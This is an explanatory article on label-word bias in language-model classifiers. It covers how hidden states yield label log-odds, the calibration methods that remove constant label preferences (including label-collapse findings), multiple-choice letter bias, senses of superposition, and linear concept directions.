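# Label-word bias and superposition in language models: why one hidden state can hold several candidate answers

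## How a hidden state becomes a label word

A language model is a program that takes text and gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. People often use such a model to classify things. To classify a product review, for example, they put it into a prompt that stops just before the verdict, then check which of two label words, "positive" or "negative", has the higher probability. Models tend to favour one label word whatever the review contains, which researchers call label-word bias. Both probabilities come from a single vector of numbers, the hidden state, which can also carry the review's topic, its language and traces of words that never appear in the output. "Superposition" is the usual name for one state carrying many things at once, though the word has at least three meanings in this field.

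### From a review to a probability

Suppose a prompt consists of the review "The battery died within a week." followed by the unfinished sentence "The overall sentiment within the Amazon product review is". The unfinished sentence is a template from *BTZSC* (2026), a benchmark for classifying text without training examples, and the class name completes it.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The split varies by model. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model then looks up each token's embedding, a vector of d numbers learned in training.

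A stack of layers refines these vectors. Each layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from other token positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector it finds. Both add to it, and Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update for layer ℓ as follows, leaving out some rescaling steps:

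h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention output + MLP output

The residual stream is the running sum at one token position, and the hidden state at a given layer is the value of that sum after the layer. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per hidden state. At any position, the hidden state after the last layer is therefore the sum of 65 vectors: the embedding, 32 attention outputs and 32 MLP outputs.

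Each position can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The final "is" of the prompt is therefore the only position with access to the entire review and template, and the model predicts the next word from there. Here, h denotes the last layer's state at this position, after the rescaling that most models apply just before the output.

What remains is one multiplication per word. Every word w in the vocabulary has an unembedding vector u_w, also d numbers long. (From here on, "word" means a word that is a single token.) The model multiplies u_w and h number by number and adds up the results. That sum is the inner product u_w · h, and it is the word's score, or logit. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

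P(w) = exp(u_w · h) / Σ_v exp(u_v · h)

where v runs over the whole vocabulary.

### Two words out of a whole vocabulary

The output so far is a distribution over many thousands of words, most of which are not useful as class labels. For example, the most likely word after "the review is" may well be "very". To get a class, the user picks one label word per class, compares only the scores of those words, and chooses the class whose word scores highest. Researchers call this assignment of words to classes a verbalizer.

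With two label words A and B the arithmetic becomes very simple. Both probabilities have the same denominator, so it cancels when one divides P(A) by P(B). Taking the logarithm leaves

log [P(A) / P(B)] = (u_A − u_B) · h

The separation between the two label words is their log-odds. The verdict is A if the separation is positive and B if it is negative. The probability of A, given that the answer is A or B, is 1 / (1 + exp(−separation)).

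The formula holds only if the output layer just takes inner products. Some models also add a fixed number b_w to each word's logit. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the unembedding as "sometimes accompanied by a bias". This bias adds the same amount, b_A − b_B, to the separation for every text.

A model without this bias term can still have label-word bias. Since h is a sum of layer outputs, the separation is a sum too, and Ferrando and colleagues use this to measure how much each component of the model favours one word over another. If a layer adds the same vector to h for every review, that vector's inner product with u_A − u_B is a constant, which favours one label exactly as a bias term would. Calibration subtracts an estimate of such a preference from the label scores, so it depends on the preference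 being roughly constant across reviews.

Apart from bias, *Beyond the Next Token* (2025) criticizes the method for looking at only one token position. If a model would have written "very positive", the method takes its score from the position where the model was about to write "very". The method also handles label words of several tokens poorly, because the formula covers only the first token.

### The same thing in two dimensions

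A state with two numbers is enough to show the geometry. Let

u_positive = (2, 1), u_negative = (1, −1), u_very = (3, 0), h = (3, −1)

The logits are 5 for "positive", 4 for "negative" and 9 for "very". After the softmax over these three words, "very" has about 97.6% of the probability, "positive" 1.8% and "negative" 0.7%. The separation is 5 − 4 = 1, so if we compare only the two label words, "positive" gets 73% and "negative" 27%. A classification can therefore look confident even when the label words together have only about 2.4% of the probability.

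The difference u_positive − u_negative is (1, 2), and it matters mostly for its direction. The projection of h onto this direction, which is the part of h that lies along it, is one fifth of (1, 2), or (0.2, 0.4). The separation depends only on that part of h. Subtracting it from h leaves (2.8, −1.4), which gives both label words a logit of 4.2.

Adding (2, −1) to h moves it at right angles to (1, 2). The new state is (5, −2), and the logits are 8, 7 and 15. The probability of "very" rises to 99.9%, but the separation between the two labels is still 1. Information stored along this second direction therefore doesn't affect the choice between them.

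A subspace is the set of points reachable by scaling and adding a few chosen directions. One direction gives a line, and two that do not lie along the same line give a plane. In a state of 4,096 numbers, the vectors at right angles to u_A − u_B form a subspace of 4,095 dimensions. Comparing the two label words uses only the one remaining dimension, so a state can determine the answer to one question and still carry a good deal of information about others.

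### Worked examples in the prompt

The prompt above is zero-shot, meaning it contains no solved examples. The user can also put several reviews with their verdicts before the new one. This often improves the model's answers without changing its weights, an effect called in-context learning. Because the weights stay fixed, u_A and u_B do too, so the examples can affect the separation only by changing h.

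Worked examples may remind the model of a task it learned in training, or they may teach it a new mapping. *In-Context Collapse in Vision-Language Models and How to Mitigate it?* (2026) separates these two effects, in models that process both images and text, by replacing natural class names with nonsense words such as "blorp". Without examples, the model performs at chance on these labels, so any accuracy above chance must come from the pairings in the prompt.

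The labels in a prompt's examples matter as well as the texts. *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), a study of detecting illicit promotions, gave a Mistral model 32 examples without labels, and it did worse than with no examples. In tasks with more than two classes, meaningful label words also beat abstract ones at every number of examples, although examples with abstract labels still did better than none. So the choice of label word affects performance even when the prompt explains what each label means.

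### Looking inside the state

Everything above concerns the last layer. Researchers mainly use three kinds of tool to study what earlier layers hold, and some support stronger claims than others.

A probe is a small classifier trained on hidden states to predict a property of the input, such as whether the review is favourable. The simplest kind is linear and learns one direction and a threshold. If a probe does well on texts it has not seen, the property can be recovered from the state. A powerful probe may partly be learning the task itself, so careful experimenters also train one on random labels and report the gap between the two accuracies. Failure is only weak evidence that the information is missing, because the probe may have been trained to predict the wrong property. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, cite a model trained on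 the board game Othello. Linear probes for black and white pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99%.

Even an accurate probe doesn't show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested this for relations between a concept and its parent category. In Qwen3 14B, linear maps often recovered the parent reasonably well from the hidden state, but the directions they identified only weakly controlled the model's word predictions. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) compares a probe with the model's own "Yes" or "No" in the same run and concludes that models can encode the direction of causation without expressing it in their answers. A wrong label word is therefore weak evidence that the hidden state lacks the right answer.

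The logit lens requires no training. It applies the model's own unembedding to the hidden state at an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers. One can follow "positive" and "negative" through the layers and see where their scores diverge. However, middle layers may not store information in the format the output layer uses. The log-odds formula is exact at the output, but Lee and colleagues warn against applying theoretical results about the final layer to earlier ones. A word that ranks high at layer 10 may disappear by the end, and information the model uses may never appear as a high-ranking word. The Jacobian lens, a newer variant, first maps the state to the final layer by its average causal effect on later outputs. Like a probe, the logit lens shows what one can decode from the hidden state. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026) classes its readings as representational rather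 than causal evidence, and therefore pairs them with interventions.

An intervention changes a hidden state and then lets the model continue its computation. Lincroft and colleagues used one prompt about the Eiffel Tower and another, "The Colosseum is in the city of", which the model completes with "Rome". When they copied the layer-20 state at "Tower" into the same layer of the Colosseum run, the completion became "Paris". The logit lens had ranked "France" first in the copied state and "Paris" only third, so its top word did not predict the completion.

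Researchers can also replace only the part of a state that lies in a chosen subspace, or delete that part, as in the two-dimensional example where deletion produced a tie. If the output changes, the edited part had an effect in that setting, but the edit may also have disturbed other information along the same directions or produced a state unlike any that normally occurs in the model. An unchanged output is harder to interpret because the model may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere or compensate in later layers.

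### Three things called superposition

Feature superposition is the oldest of the three senses of "superposition" in this field. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "is in French". *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) uses "superposition" to mean that a layer with n dimensions may linearly represent many more than n features. The features' directions overlap because they cannot all be at right angles to one another. Barez and colleagues still consider feature superposition a hypothesis for large language models.

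"Superposition" has a second sense, which concerns the model's output. In *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024) wrote a prompt of addition examples with answers in digits, English, French and Spanish, then asked for 91 + 83. Llama-3 70B spread its probability over the correct sum in more than one of these forms. Xiong and colleagues call this task superposition and stress that it is distinct from the overlap of features.

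The third concerns the model's input. An experimenter can feed in a weighted average of several token embeddings, called an embedding mixture, instead of the embedding of one token. Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026) call this forced superposition in *The Illusion of Superposition?* because the experimenter puts the mixture there.

Each of these three phenomena can occur without the others. Feature superposition concerns the directions a model uses across all its inputs. A model might represent a million features in 4,096 dimensions and still put 99.9% of its probability on a single word for any given prompt. Nor is an evenly split output evidence of superposition. If two label words have unembedding vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the hidden state is (3, 3), both words get a logit of 3, even though the two directions fit in two dimensions without overlapping.

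A mixture at the input does not always persist into later layers. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues found that ordinary pretrained models reduced such mixtures to a single interpretation within the first few layers. They looked, mainly with the logit lens, for a hidden state that encodes several candidate next words. Their negative result is evidence against that kind of encoding, but it does not address whether the same states hold more features than they have dimensions.

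## Why models favour some label words, and how the preference is measured and removed

Averaging h over many texts splits the separation between two label words, (u_A − u_B) · h, into two parts for any one text x:

separation(x) = (u_A − u_B) · mean(h) + (u_A − u_B) · (h(x) − mean(h))

The first part is the same for every text, and it is the label-word bias if half of the texts come from each class. The second part varies from text to text, so only it can distinguish a favourable review from an unfavourable one.

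Suppose a model gives four reviews separations of +3.1, +0.9, +2.7 and +1.3, where a separation above zero means "positive". The first and third reviews are favourable and the other two are not. All four separations are above zero, so the model labels every review "positive" and gets half of them right. But the favourable reviews have the highest separations. Subtracting the mean of 2.0 leaves +1.1, −1.1, +0.7 and −0.7, which makes all four labels correct.

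Someone with only one review to classify has no mean to subtract, but they could put a placeholder such as "N/A" in place of the review and use the model's separation on that as the bias. If that separation is 0.5, subtracting it leaves +2.6, +0.4, +2.2 and +0.8, and no label changes. Both corrections move the threshold between the labels, but here only subtracting the mean moves it far enough to change a label. Neither changes the order of the reviews, so calibration can't correct a bad ranking.

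### Where the preference comes from

Much of the early work used GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found that its accuracy on film reviews depended heavily on the order of the worked examples in the prompt. Reordering one set of four examples changed the accuracy of a 2.7-billion-parameter version from 54.3% to 93.4%. They traced this instability to the model favouring labels that were frequent among the examples, labels near the end of the prompt, and words common in its training data. The bias towards late labels could outweigh the bias towards frequent ones. After three positive examples and one final negative one, the model answered "Negative" for nearly 90% of reviews.

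The third bias doesn't depend on the examples. On a balanced set of texts about 14 topics, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist". How often it chose each topic name had a correlation of 0.67 with the name's frequency on the web.

Zhao and colleagues also observed that these biases usually add up to a simple shift in the output. For one sentiment prompt, raising the probability threshold for "Positive" from 50% to 68% brought accuracy to 94%. This would be expected if the bias is mostly constant and the part of the output that varies with the text is intact.

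A label word can also lose probability to its synonyms. Suppose that after a mildly favourable review a model gives 60% of its probability to praise and 30% to criticism. If "positive", "good" and "great" get 20% each while "negative" gets all 30%, the predicted label is "negative". Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this effect in *Surface Form Competition*. In one of their examples, the question is what a person should use to submerge himself in water, and "Whirlpool bath" is the only sensible option. Much of the probability goes to "Bathtub", which is not on the list. Comparing only the two label words does not remove this competition, because the competition lowers one word's score more than the other's.

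The subject matter of the texts can also make a model favour a label word. Fei, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning*, gave GPT-J, an open six-billion-parameter model, random words from a collection of tweets used for detecting hate speech. Although the words formed no sentence, the model gave "hate" a probability of 0.95 and "neutral" 0.05. Random English words produced no such preference. The tweets' vocabulary thus adds about 2.9 to the log-odds of "hate", even though the two classes are nearly equal in size. Fei and colleagues call this domain-label bias, and distinguish it from a preference for the label names and from the effects of the prompt's template and examples. On the datasets where it was large, GPT-J rarely did better than random guessing.

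In principle, interference between overlapping features could also add to the constant, a possibility that belongs with the account of feature superposition.

### Heads and MLP vectors that favour a label

These studies changed the input and watched the output. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *UniBias*, looked for the parts of Llama-2 7B that produce the bias. Their method relies on the fact that an MLP's output is a weighted sum of vectors:

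MLP output = m_1 v_1 + m_2 v_2 + …

The vectors v_i stay the same after training, so a term whose weight m_i barely changes from text to text adds nearly the same amount to the separation for every text.

Zhou, Feng and colleagues applied the unembedding to each v_i and added up the label logits from the vectors where a label ranked among the ten highest-scoring words. The total was higher for "positive" than for "negative", and Llama-2 predicted "positive" more often when given no examples. Both gaps were wider for "good" and "bad", and both were reversed for "satisfied" and "disappointed". The calculation used no input text, so this agreement suggests that part of the preference comes from the weights, though only three word pairs were compared.

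Attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention layer) accounted for the preference for recent examples. Head 29 in layer 16 put most of its weight on the last example in the prompt, even when the experimenters swapped the examples. Head 19 in the same layer gave both examples about equal weight on average, but for any particular review it tended to attend more to the example with the matching label. This pattern alone would have classified 35 of 40 reviews correctly.

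UniBias finds such components automatically with three tests. The component's output must relate strongly to the label words, favour some of them over others, and vary little across texts. The third test is the most important, because a component that favours "positive" only after favourable reviews is responding correctly to the text. The method then sets the selected components to zero. Over 12 datasets with one example per class, average accuracy rose from 67.1% to 70.5% in Llama-2 7B and from 72.5% to 75.5% in the 13B version. In the smaller model, accuracy rose from 87.2% to 94.5% on film reviews but only from 53.8% to 55.0% on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another.

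Removing the components changed accuracy, so the evidence is causal, but it doesn't show that getting the benefit requires intervening inside the model. Zhou, Feng and colleagues chose the cut-offs for their three tests by searching for those that gave the most balanced label scores on 20 examples per class, so their method also uses task data to balance the labels. They compared it with three earlier calibration methods but not with subtracting the batch mean.

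### Choosing what to subtract

"Calibration" has a second meaning in statistics, where it concerns whether a model that is 80% confident is right 80% of the time. The methods here only try to remove a preference between labels. The three best known score a label word y as follows, where x is the text and C is the rest of the prompt, including any examples:

Contextual calibration: score(y) = P(y | x, C) / P(y | "N/A", C)

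Conditional PMI: score(y) = P(y | x) / P(y | domain premise)

Batch calibration: score(y) = log P(y | x, C) − (1/M) Σ_i log P(y | x_i, C)

Zhao and colleagues introduced contextual calibration, and they average the denominator over "N/A", "[MASK]" and an empty string. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more likely the label becomes once the text is known. Its domain premise is a short, neutral piece of the prompt, usually the ending. For the review prompt, it could be "The overall sentiment within the Amazon product review is" with no review before it. In batch calibration, x_1 to x_M are x and the other texts awaiting classification.

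In logarithms, each method subtracts a reference value from the separation, and the methods differ only in where that value comes from. In one of Zhao and colleagues' prompts, GPT-3 scored "N/A" as 61.8% positive. This gives a reference value of log(0.618/0.382), or about 0.48, which is close to the 0.5 that was too small to help in the four-review case.

Conditional PMI improved the largest GPT-3's accuracy on most, but not all, of Holtzman and colleagues' multiple-choice datasets. Compared with picking the most probable answer, it raised accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on the science questions of OpenBookQA, but lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on the easier half of ARC, another science dataset.

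A weakness of placeholders is that they are not really free of content. Fei and colleagues found that correcting GPT-J with "N/A" pushed its sentiment verdicts towards "positive", and that even a single random English word made a better reference on average. Their own method, domain-context calibration, averages the model's label probabilities over 20 strings of random words from the task's texts, each as long as a typical text. On three sets of tweets with large domain-label bias and eight examples in the prompt, GPT-J scored 50.8 without correction, 48.4 with contextual calibration and 64.2 with random words from the task. (The scale is macro-F1, an accuracy measure out of 100 that weights all classes equally.)

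Random words also fail when the task is to compare two texts. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Batch Calibration* that with "N/A" as both the question and the answer, a model may reasonably predict that the second follows from the first. Random strings may also happen to be related. With Google's PaLM 2-S on QNLI, where the model must judge whether a sentence answers a question, contextual calibration lowered accuracy from 81.2% to 56.9%, and calibrating with random words from the task lowered it to 65.6%. Batch calibration, which subtracts the batch mean, raised it to 82.5%. Across 13 tasks, average accuracy was 66.2% uncorrected, 62.4% with contextual calibration and 74.4% with batch calibration.

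Real texts make the best reference, but the mean separation must be calculated from more than one of them. With only one text, the mean equals that text's own separation, so the corrected score is always zero. Zhou, Wan and colleagues list this need for a batch as a limitation, though they found that about ten unlabelled texts were enough for good results. A running average also works when texts arrive over time.

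Class balance is a more serious difficulty. Let p be the share of favourable reviews in the batch, b the label-word bias, and b + s and b − s the average separations of favourable and unfavourable reviews. The batch mean is then

b + (2p − 1) s

which equals b only when p is one half. In the four-review example, b is 2.0 and s is 0.9. Now take a batch from the same model in which 90% of the reviews are favourable, half of them scoring 3.1 and half 2.7, while the rest score 0.9 or 1.3 in equal numbers. The mean is 2.72, so every favourable review that scores 2.7 becomes "negative". Accuracy falls from 90% without any correction to 55% with it. The method can't tell a model that favours "positive" from a batch that really is mostly positive.

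One remedy is to use some labelled texts. Zhou, Wan and colleagues multiply the batch mean by a strength that they tune on labelled data. This raised PaLM 2-S's accuracy on MRPC, a paraphrase task, from 68.6% to 74.3%, so the plain mean was not the best reference there. *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) computes the mean from a separate calibration set, which must contain equally many items of each class for the reason shown in the formula. About 100 questions were enough. On yes/no questions about short stories, this correction raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 59.0% to 87.9%, compared with 85.5% for batch calibration and 70.8% for contextual calibration. On the science and mathematics questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, contextual calibration lowered the same model's accuracy by 10.5 points, while the other two methods changed it by less than half a point.

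Bhatt and Ivanova also tested whether a correction can be reused. They counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the reduction in bias. The success rate was only 10% for transfers to another model in the same family, 10% for another prompt format and 22% for another dataset. One therefore has to measure the correction constant again whenever the model, prompt or task changes.

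### When every text gets the same label

In the most extreme cases, the constant is so large that the text no longer affects the verdict. Guo and Yuan (2026) call this label collapse, and their paper, *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, is the most systematic study of it so far. They tested five models with eight or nine billion parameters. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B-Base generate text from left to right. LLaDA-8B-Base, LLaDA-8B-Instruct and iLLaDA-8B-Base are diffusion language models, which start from masked positions and fill them in over several steps. The separation is defined the same way for both kinds, except that in a diffusion model it is measured at the masked answer position.

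Each prompt contained up to 30 examples from two classes, and the experimenters varied the words that stood for the classes. They used 20 word pairs, ranging from "positive"/"negative" and "safe"/"unsafe" to "cat"/"dog". They arranged the examples in four ways: alternating, all of one class before the other, in blocks of three, and shuffled. Each condition used 200 queries. A model counted as collapsed if it gave one label at least 80% of the time and its accuracy was no better than 60%.

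When the labels were "circle" and "square", the models answered "circle" more than 80% of the time in 170 of 172 conditions with four or more examples. "Strong" and "weak" worked in all five models, and the other 18 pairs fell in between. Ten of the 20 pairs (antonyms such as "strong"/"weak" and "fast"/"slow") used the same film reviews as examples, so only the label words differed. With eight alternating examples, LLaDA-8B-Base answered "strong" for 49% of reviews when the choice was "strong" or "weak", but "fast" for 100% when it was "fast" or "slow".

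Accuracy alone gives little sign of this. On a balanced test, a model that always answers "circle" scores 50%, as does one that guesses at random, and as did the model in the four-review example, which had ranked its reviews perfectly. On a test with 90% of one class, a collapsed model could score 90%. Counting how often each label appears would expose the constant answer, but the separations are needed to show whether the texts still differ underneath it. The separations also predicted behaviour well. When the average separation in a condition was larger than 3 in either direction, at least 80% of the model's written answers fell on one side in 92.5% of cases.

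#### Which word wins

Guo and Yuan then asked what determines the direction of collapse. They measured each model's separation with the query but no examples, and compared its sign with the direction of collapse when the prompt contained examples. The two agreed in 33 of 45 collapsed combinations of model and word pair. When the query was left out as well, they agreed in 28 of 37. Word frequency was a much worse predictor. Of 14 cases where one label word was at least 2.5 times as common as the other, the collapse favoured the more common word in 7, which is no better than chance.

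This fits poorly with the correlation of 0.67 that Zhao and colleagues reported for GPT-3. Both samples are small, and they cover different things: theirs covers 14 topic names in one model, while the other covers pairs of words in several models. Frequency may well contribute to a model's prior preference without predicting it reliably. When choosing label words, it is safer to measure the preference in the model than to rely on a frequency list.

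The prior preference explains only part of the bias. Without examples, iLLaDA leaned towards "safe" over "unsafe", but with four or more examples it answered "unsafe" in all 51 conditions. iLLaDA and LLaDA-8B-Base began with similar preferences for "positive" over "negative", yet the examples corrected only iLLaDA, which reached 87–96% accuracy. The order of the examples also mattered for some pairs. With "ancient" and "modern", three of the five models collapsed to "ancient" when the examples alternated between classes, and all five collapsed to "modern" when the examples were grouped by class.

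Some of the order effects were the opposite of those in GPT-3. An alternating prompt with an odd number of examples ends on a positive example and has one more positive than negative, yet in several cases this made the positive word less likely. Guo and Yuan have no explanation for this. They also mention that a space after the final colon in an earlier version of their template changed the direction of the bias.

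#### Where in the network the bias appears

Guo and Yuan applied the logit lens to three of the models, from the embeddings up to layer 32. In Llama-3 and iLLaDA, the label separation stayed near zero through the middle layers and peaked between layers 29 and 32. In LLaDA-8B-Base, the separation was already large at the embeddings for four of the ten pairs, including "circle"/"square", while other pairs peaked at layers 26 to 29.

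Guo and Yuan conclude that the bias arises at or before the output projection and that the middle layers do not correct it. The logit lens can miss information that the middle layers encode in another format, so the late peaks don't show that the bias originates late. The biased head in Llama-2 was in layer 16, about halfway through the model. Finding the components responsible would require a method like the masking in UniBias.

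#### What each correction repaired

Guo and Yuan applied several calibrations to the separations for 86 combinations of model and word pair, each with eight examples. Forty-five of these combinations had collapsed.

| Method | Reference value | Collapsed conditions repaired, of 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual calibration | Three placeholders | 16 |
| Domain-context calibration | Random words from the task | 16 |
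| PMI variant | The same query without examples | 4 |
| Batch calibration | Mean of the test batch | 45 balanced, 36 of them accurate again |

Batch calibration restores balance almost by construction, because subtracting the mean from any roughly symmetrical set of numbers, even random ones, puts about half of them on each side of zero. The balance it restored in all 45 conditions is therefore weaker evidence than the recovery of accuracy in 36 of them. In those 36, the hidden state had still carried the answer along u_A − u_B, but a constant had hidden it. In the other nine, the centred separations contained no information about the query. The test queries were also evenly split between the classes, which suits batch calibration best. Guo and Yuan treat the method as a way to locate the bias, not as a fix for deployed systems.

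Contextual calibration failed mostly because the separation it measured on the placeholder was too small. Among the 38 most severely collapsed conditions, it worked in none of the 18 where the placeholder's separation was less than 55% of the average separation on real queries. It worked in four of the five where the ratio was at least 80%. In the four-review example, the placeholder's separation is 0.5 and the average on real queries is 2.0, a ratio of 25%. The placeholder measures the model's preference when there is nothing to classify, but much of the constant seems to appear only when the prompt contains a real text.

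The gap between batch and contextual calibration widened with more labels. Guo and Yuan sorted news articles into four topics using sets of four label words, some of them unrelated to the topics. Batch calibration repaired 824 of 894 collapsed conditions, while contextual calibration repaired 49. The word the model favoured without examples also predicted the winning word less well than it had with fewer labels, matching it in 33% of collapsed conditions, compared with 25% expected by chance.

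When labels span several tokens, models are also biased towards classes whose names have a particular length. In *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025) adjust each label's probability for its number of tokens before calibrating. Guo and Yuan tried this on 15 collapsed conditions and it repaired none, so label length does not seem to drive collapse.

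These results all come from models of one size, with a single template for each pair. Bhatt and Ivanova found that larger and instruction-tuned models usually spread their answers more evenly, so collapse this severe may be less common in stronger models.

### Answer letters in multiple-choice tests

The letters A to D in a multiple-choice test are also label words, and models favour some of them. *SCOPE* (2025) reports that on questions with four options, the versions of ChatGPT and Llama it tested chose the first most often, while Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Pro favoured the last. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the correct answer through all four positions and found that some models avoided D. Such a test can't show whether a model is avoiding the letter or the position, because D is always last. Zhou, Feng and colleagues found both biases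 in Llama-2, with MLP vectors that favoured the letter "A" and an attention head that favoured whichever option came first.

A common way to measure this bias is to see how unevenly a model's answers fall across the letters. Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, show that this number mixes two different things. They ask every question once for each rotation of its options, so that every option appears once at every letter. If the model sticks to the same option throughout, its answers land once on each letter and add nothing to the unevenness. Only questions on which the answer changes can do so. The standard deviation of the letter shares is therefore exactly

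unevenness = flip rate × positional skew

where the flip rate is the fraction of questions whose chosen option changes with the order, and the positional skew is the standard deviation of the letter shares among those questions alone.

Suppose one model changes its answer on 20% of questions, with 70% of its answers to those questions falling on A and 10% on each other letter. A second model changes its answer on 60% of questions, with 40% falling on A and 20% on each other letter. If their remaining answers are spread evenly over the four letters, both models choose A 34% of the time and each other letter 22% of the time. They therefore get the same bias score, although the first has a strong preference that affects few questions and the second has a mild one that affects most.

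Ok and colleagues measured both factors, the flip rate and the skew, for 41 models on 12 benchmarks. The flip rate fell steeply as accuracy rose, and flips were concentrated on questions where the two leading options had similar probabilities. The skew followed the model's prior preference for particular letters. Calibration, which subtracts an estimate of that preference, reduced the skew but barely changed the flip rate. It also made accuracy depend less on the position of the correct answer. Before correction, moving every correct answer to the same letter could change accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, depending on the letter. A variant of batch calibration reduced this to 8.2 points, and PriDe, which estimates the letter preference from reordered questions, reduced it to 9.6.

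Applying one constant per letter leaves most flips in place, as expected if the part of the separation that varies with the question is small. Moving the threshold would then stop some close calls from flipping but make others flip, for a net change near zero. Combining the model's probabilities from an ordering and its reverse reduced flips by about a third. Part of that reduction came from questions on which the model now gave the same wrong answer every time. The share of such questions rose by 6.2 percentage points, while accuracy rose by 2.8 points.

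## Concepts and labels as directions in the hidden state

One direction in the hidden state, u_A − u_B, separates two label words. For "positive" and "negative", that direction might represent sentiment in general or only those two words. Under the linear representation hypothesis, language models represent concepts such as sentiment, gender or language as directions or low-dimensional subspaces in the hidden state. If the hypothesis is right, u_good − u_bad should point in roughly the same direction as u_positive − u_negative.

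### From word analogies to three claims

The idea is older than transformers. In 2013 Mikolov and colleagues studied the word vectors of a recurrent neural network, an earlier kind of language model. They found that "king" minus "queen" gave about the same vector as "man" minus "woman". One can therefore complete the analogy "man is to woman as king is to …" by computing

woman − man + king

and choosing the word whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the result. Cosine similarity is the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.

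The method worked well only on some relations. Lee and colleagues note that GloVe, a widely used set of word vectors, reached 75% accuracy on one kind of analogy test but less than 30% on a larger one called BATS.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguish three claims that people call the linear representation hypothesis. The first, from Mikolov, is that when word pairs differ only in one concept, the differences between their vectors are parallel. The second is that a linear probe can read the concept from the hidden state. The third is that adding a suitable vector to the hidden state changes the concept in the output without changing other concepts.

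One of these claims can be true while another is false. If most French text in the training data were about men, a probe for French could score well partly by detecting text about men. The difference between the vectors for an English word and its French translation would not reflect that correlation.

### One vector to read a concept, another to change it

Park and colleagues define a concept as something one can change in the output while keeping everything else fixed. Changing gender, for example, turns "king" into "queen" and "man" into "woman". Two concepts are causally separable if one can vary them independently. Gender and language are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English-to-French and English-to-Russian are not, because a word can't become both French and Russian.

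Each concept then has two vectors. The reading direction r comes from the unembedding vectors. For every word pair A and B that differs only in the concept, u_A − u_B = α r, where α is a positive number that may vary from pair to pair. Putting this into the formula for the separation gives

log [P(A) / P(B)] = α (r · h)

so r works as a linear probe, and one can find it without training on any hidden states.

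Llama-2 preferred the favourable word in "positive"/"negative" but the unfavourable word in "satisfied"/"disappointed". If the two pairs shared a reading direction exactly, their separations would have the same sign for every hidden state. The differences between label words therefore probably contain a good deal besides sentiment.

The steering direction s is the vector one adds to h to change the concept. Ideally, it is the difference between the hidden states after two contexts such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England,". It must have a positive inner product with its own concept's reading direction and a zero inner product with the reading direction of every separable concept.

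The two vectors need not be the same. Suppose the reading directions in a two-dimensional state are

r_sentiment = (1, 0), r_French = (1, 1)

and every α is 1. Adding (1, 1) to h raises the log-odds of French by 2, but it also raises the log-odds of "positive" by 1. Adding (0, 1) raises French by 1 and does nothing to sentiment. The steering direction for French is therefore (0, 1), which lies at 45 degrees to its reading direction. For sentiment it is (1, −1).

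### Why cosine similarity can mislead

The model's probabilities don't determine the cosine similarity between two reading directions, because they depend only on the inner products u_w · h, and many different sets of vectors give the same inner products. The reading directions for French and praise above have a cosine similarity of 0.71. Replacing every unembedding vector (x, y) by (x − y, y) and every hidden state (x, y) by (x, x + y) leaves every probability unchanged, but the reading directions become (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.

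Training scores a model only on its probabilities, so there is no obvious reason for raw cosines to reflect meaning. The problem is worse for cosines between a probe and a steering vector. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that both are lists of d numbers but transform differently when the coordinates change, as u and h do here. Comparing them requires choosing an inner product, and researchers often don't state which one they chose.

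Park and colleagues choose an inner product that puts the directions of separable concepts at right angles, and call it the causal inner product. In coordinates where it becomes the ordinary inner product, each concept's reading and steering directions are the same. The replacement above does this by turning the steering directions (1, −1) and (0, 1) into (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are also the reading directions in the new coordinates.

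To calculate the product for a real model, they assume that if one picks a word at random from the vocabulary, its value on one concept reveals nothing about its value on a separable concept. A random word's being French, for instance, says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This leads to

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(u)⁻¹ b

where Cov(u) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors over the vocabulary. The formula gives less weight to directions in which the whole vocabulary varies a lot. The steering direction is then s = Cov(u)⁻¹ r. The assumption doesn't fix the inner product completely. It leaves d numbers free, and Park and colleagues set them all to 1 without a principle for preferring that choice.

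One study tested 27 concepts in LLaMA-2 7B, including verb endings, capital cities and translations between languages. For 26 of them, the difference between the words in a pair lined up with the direction estimated from the other pairs far better than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as "bus" and "seats".

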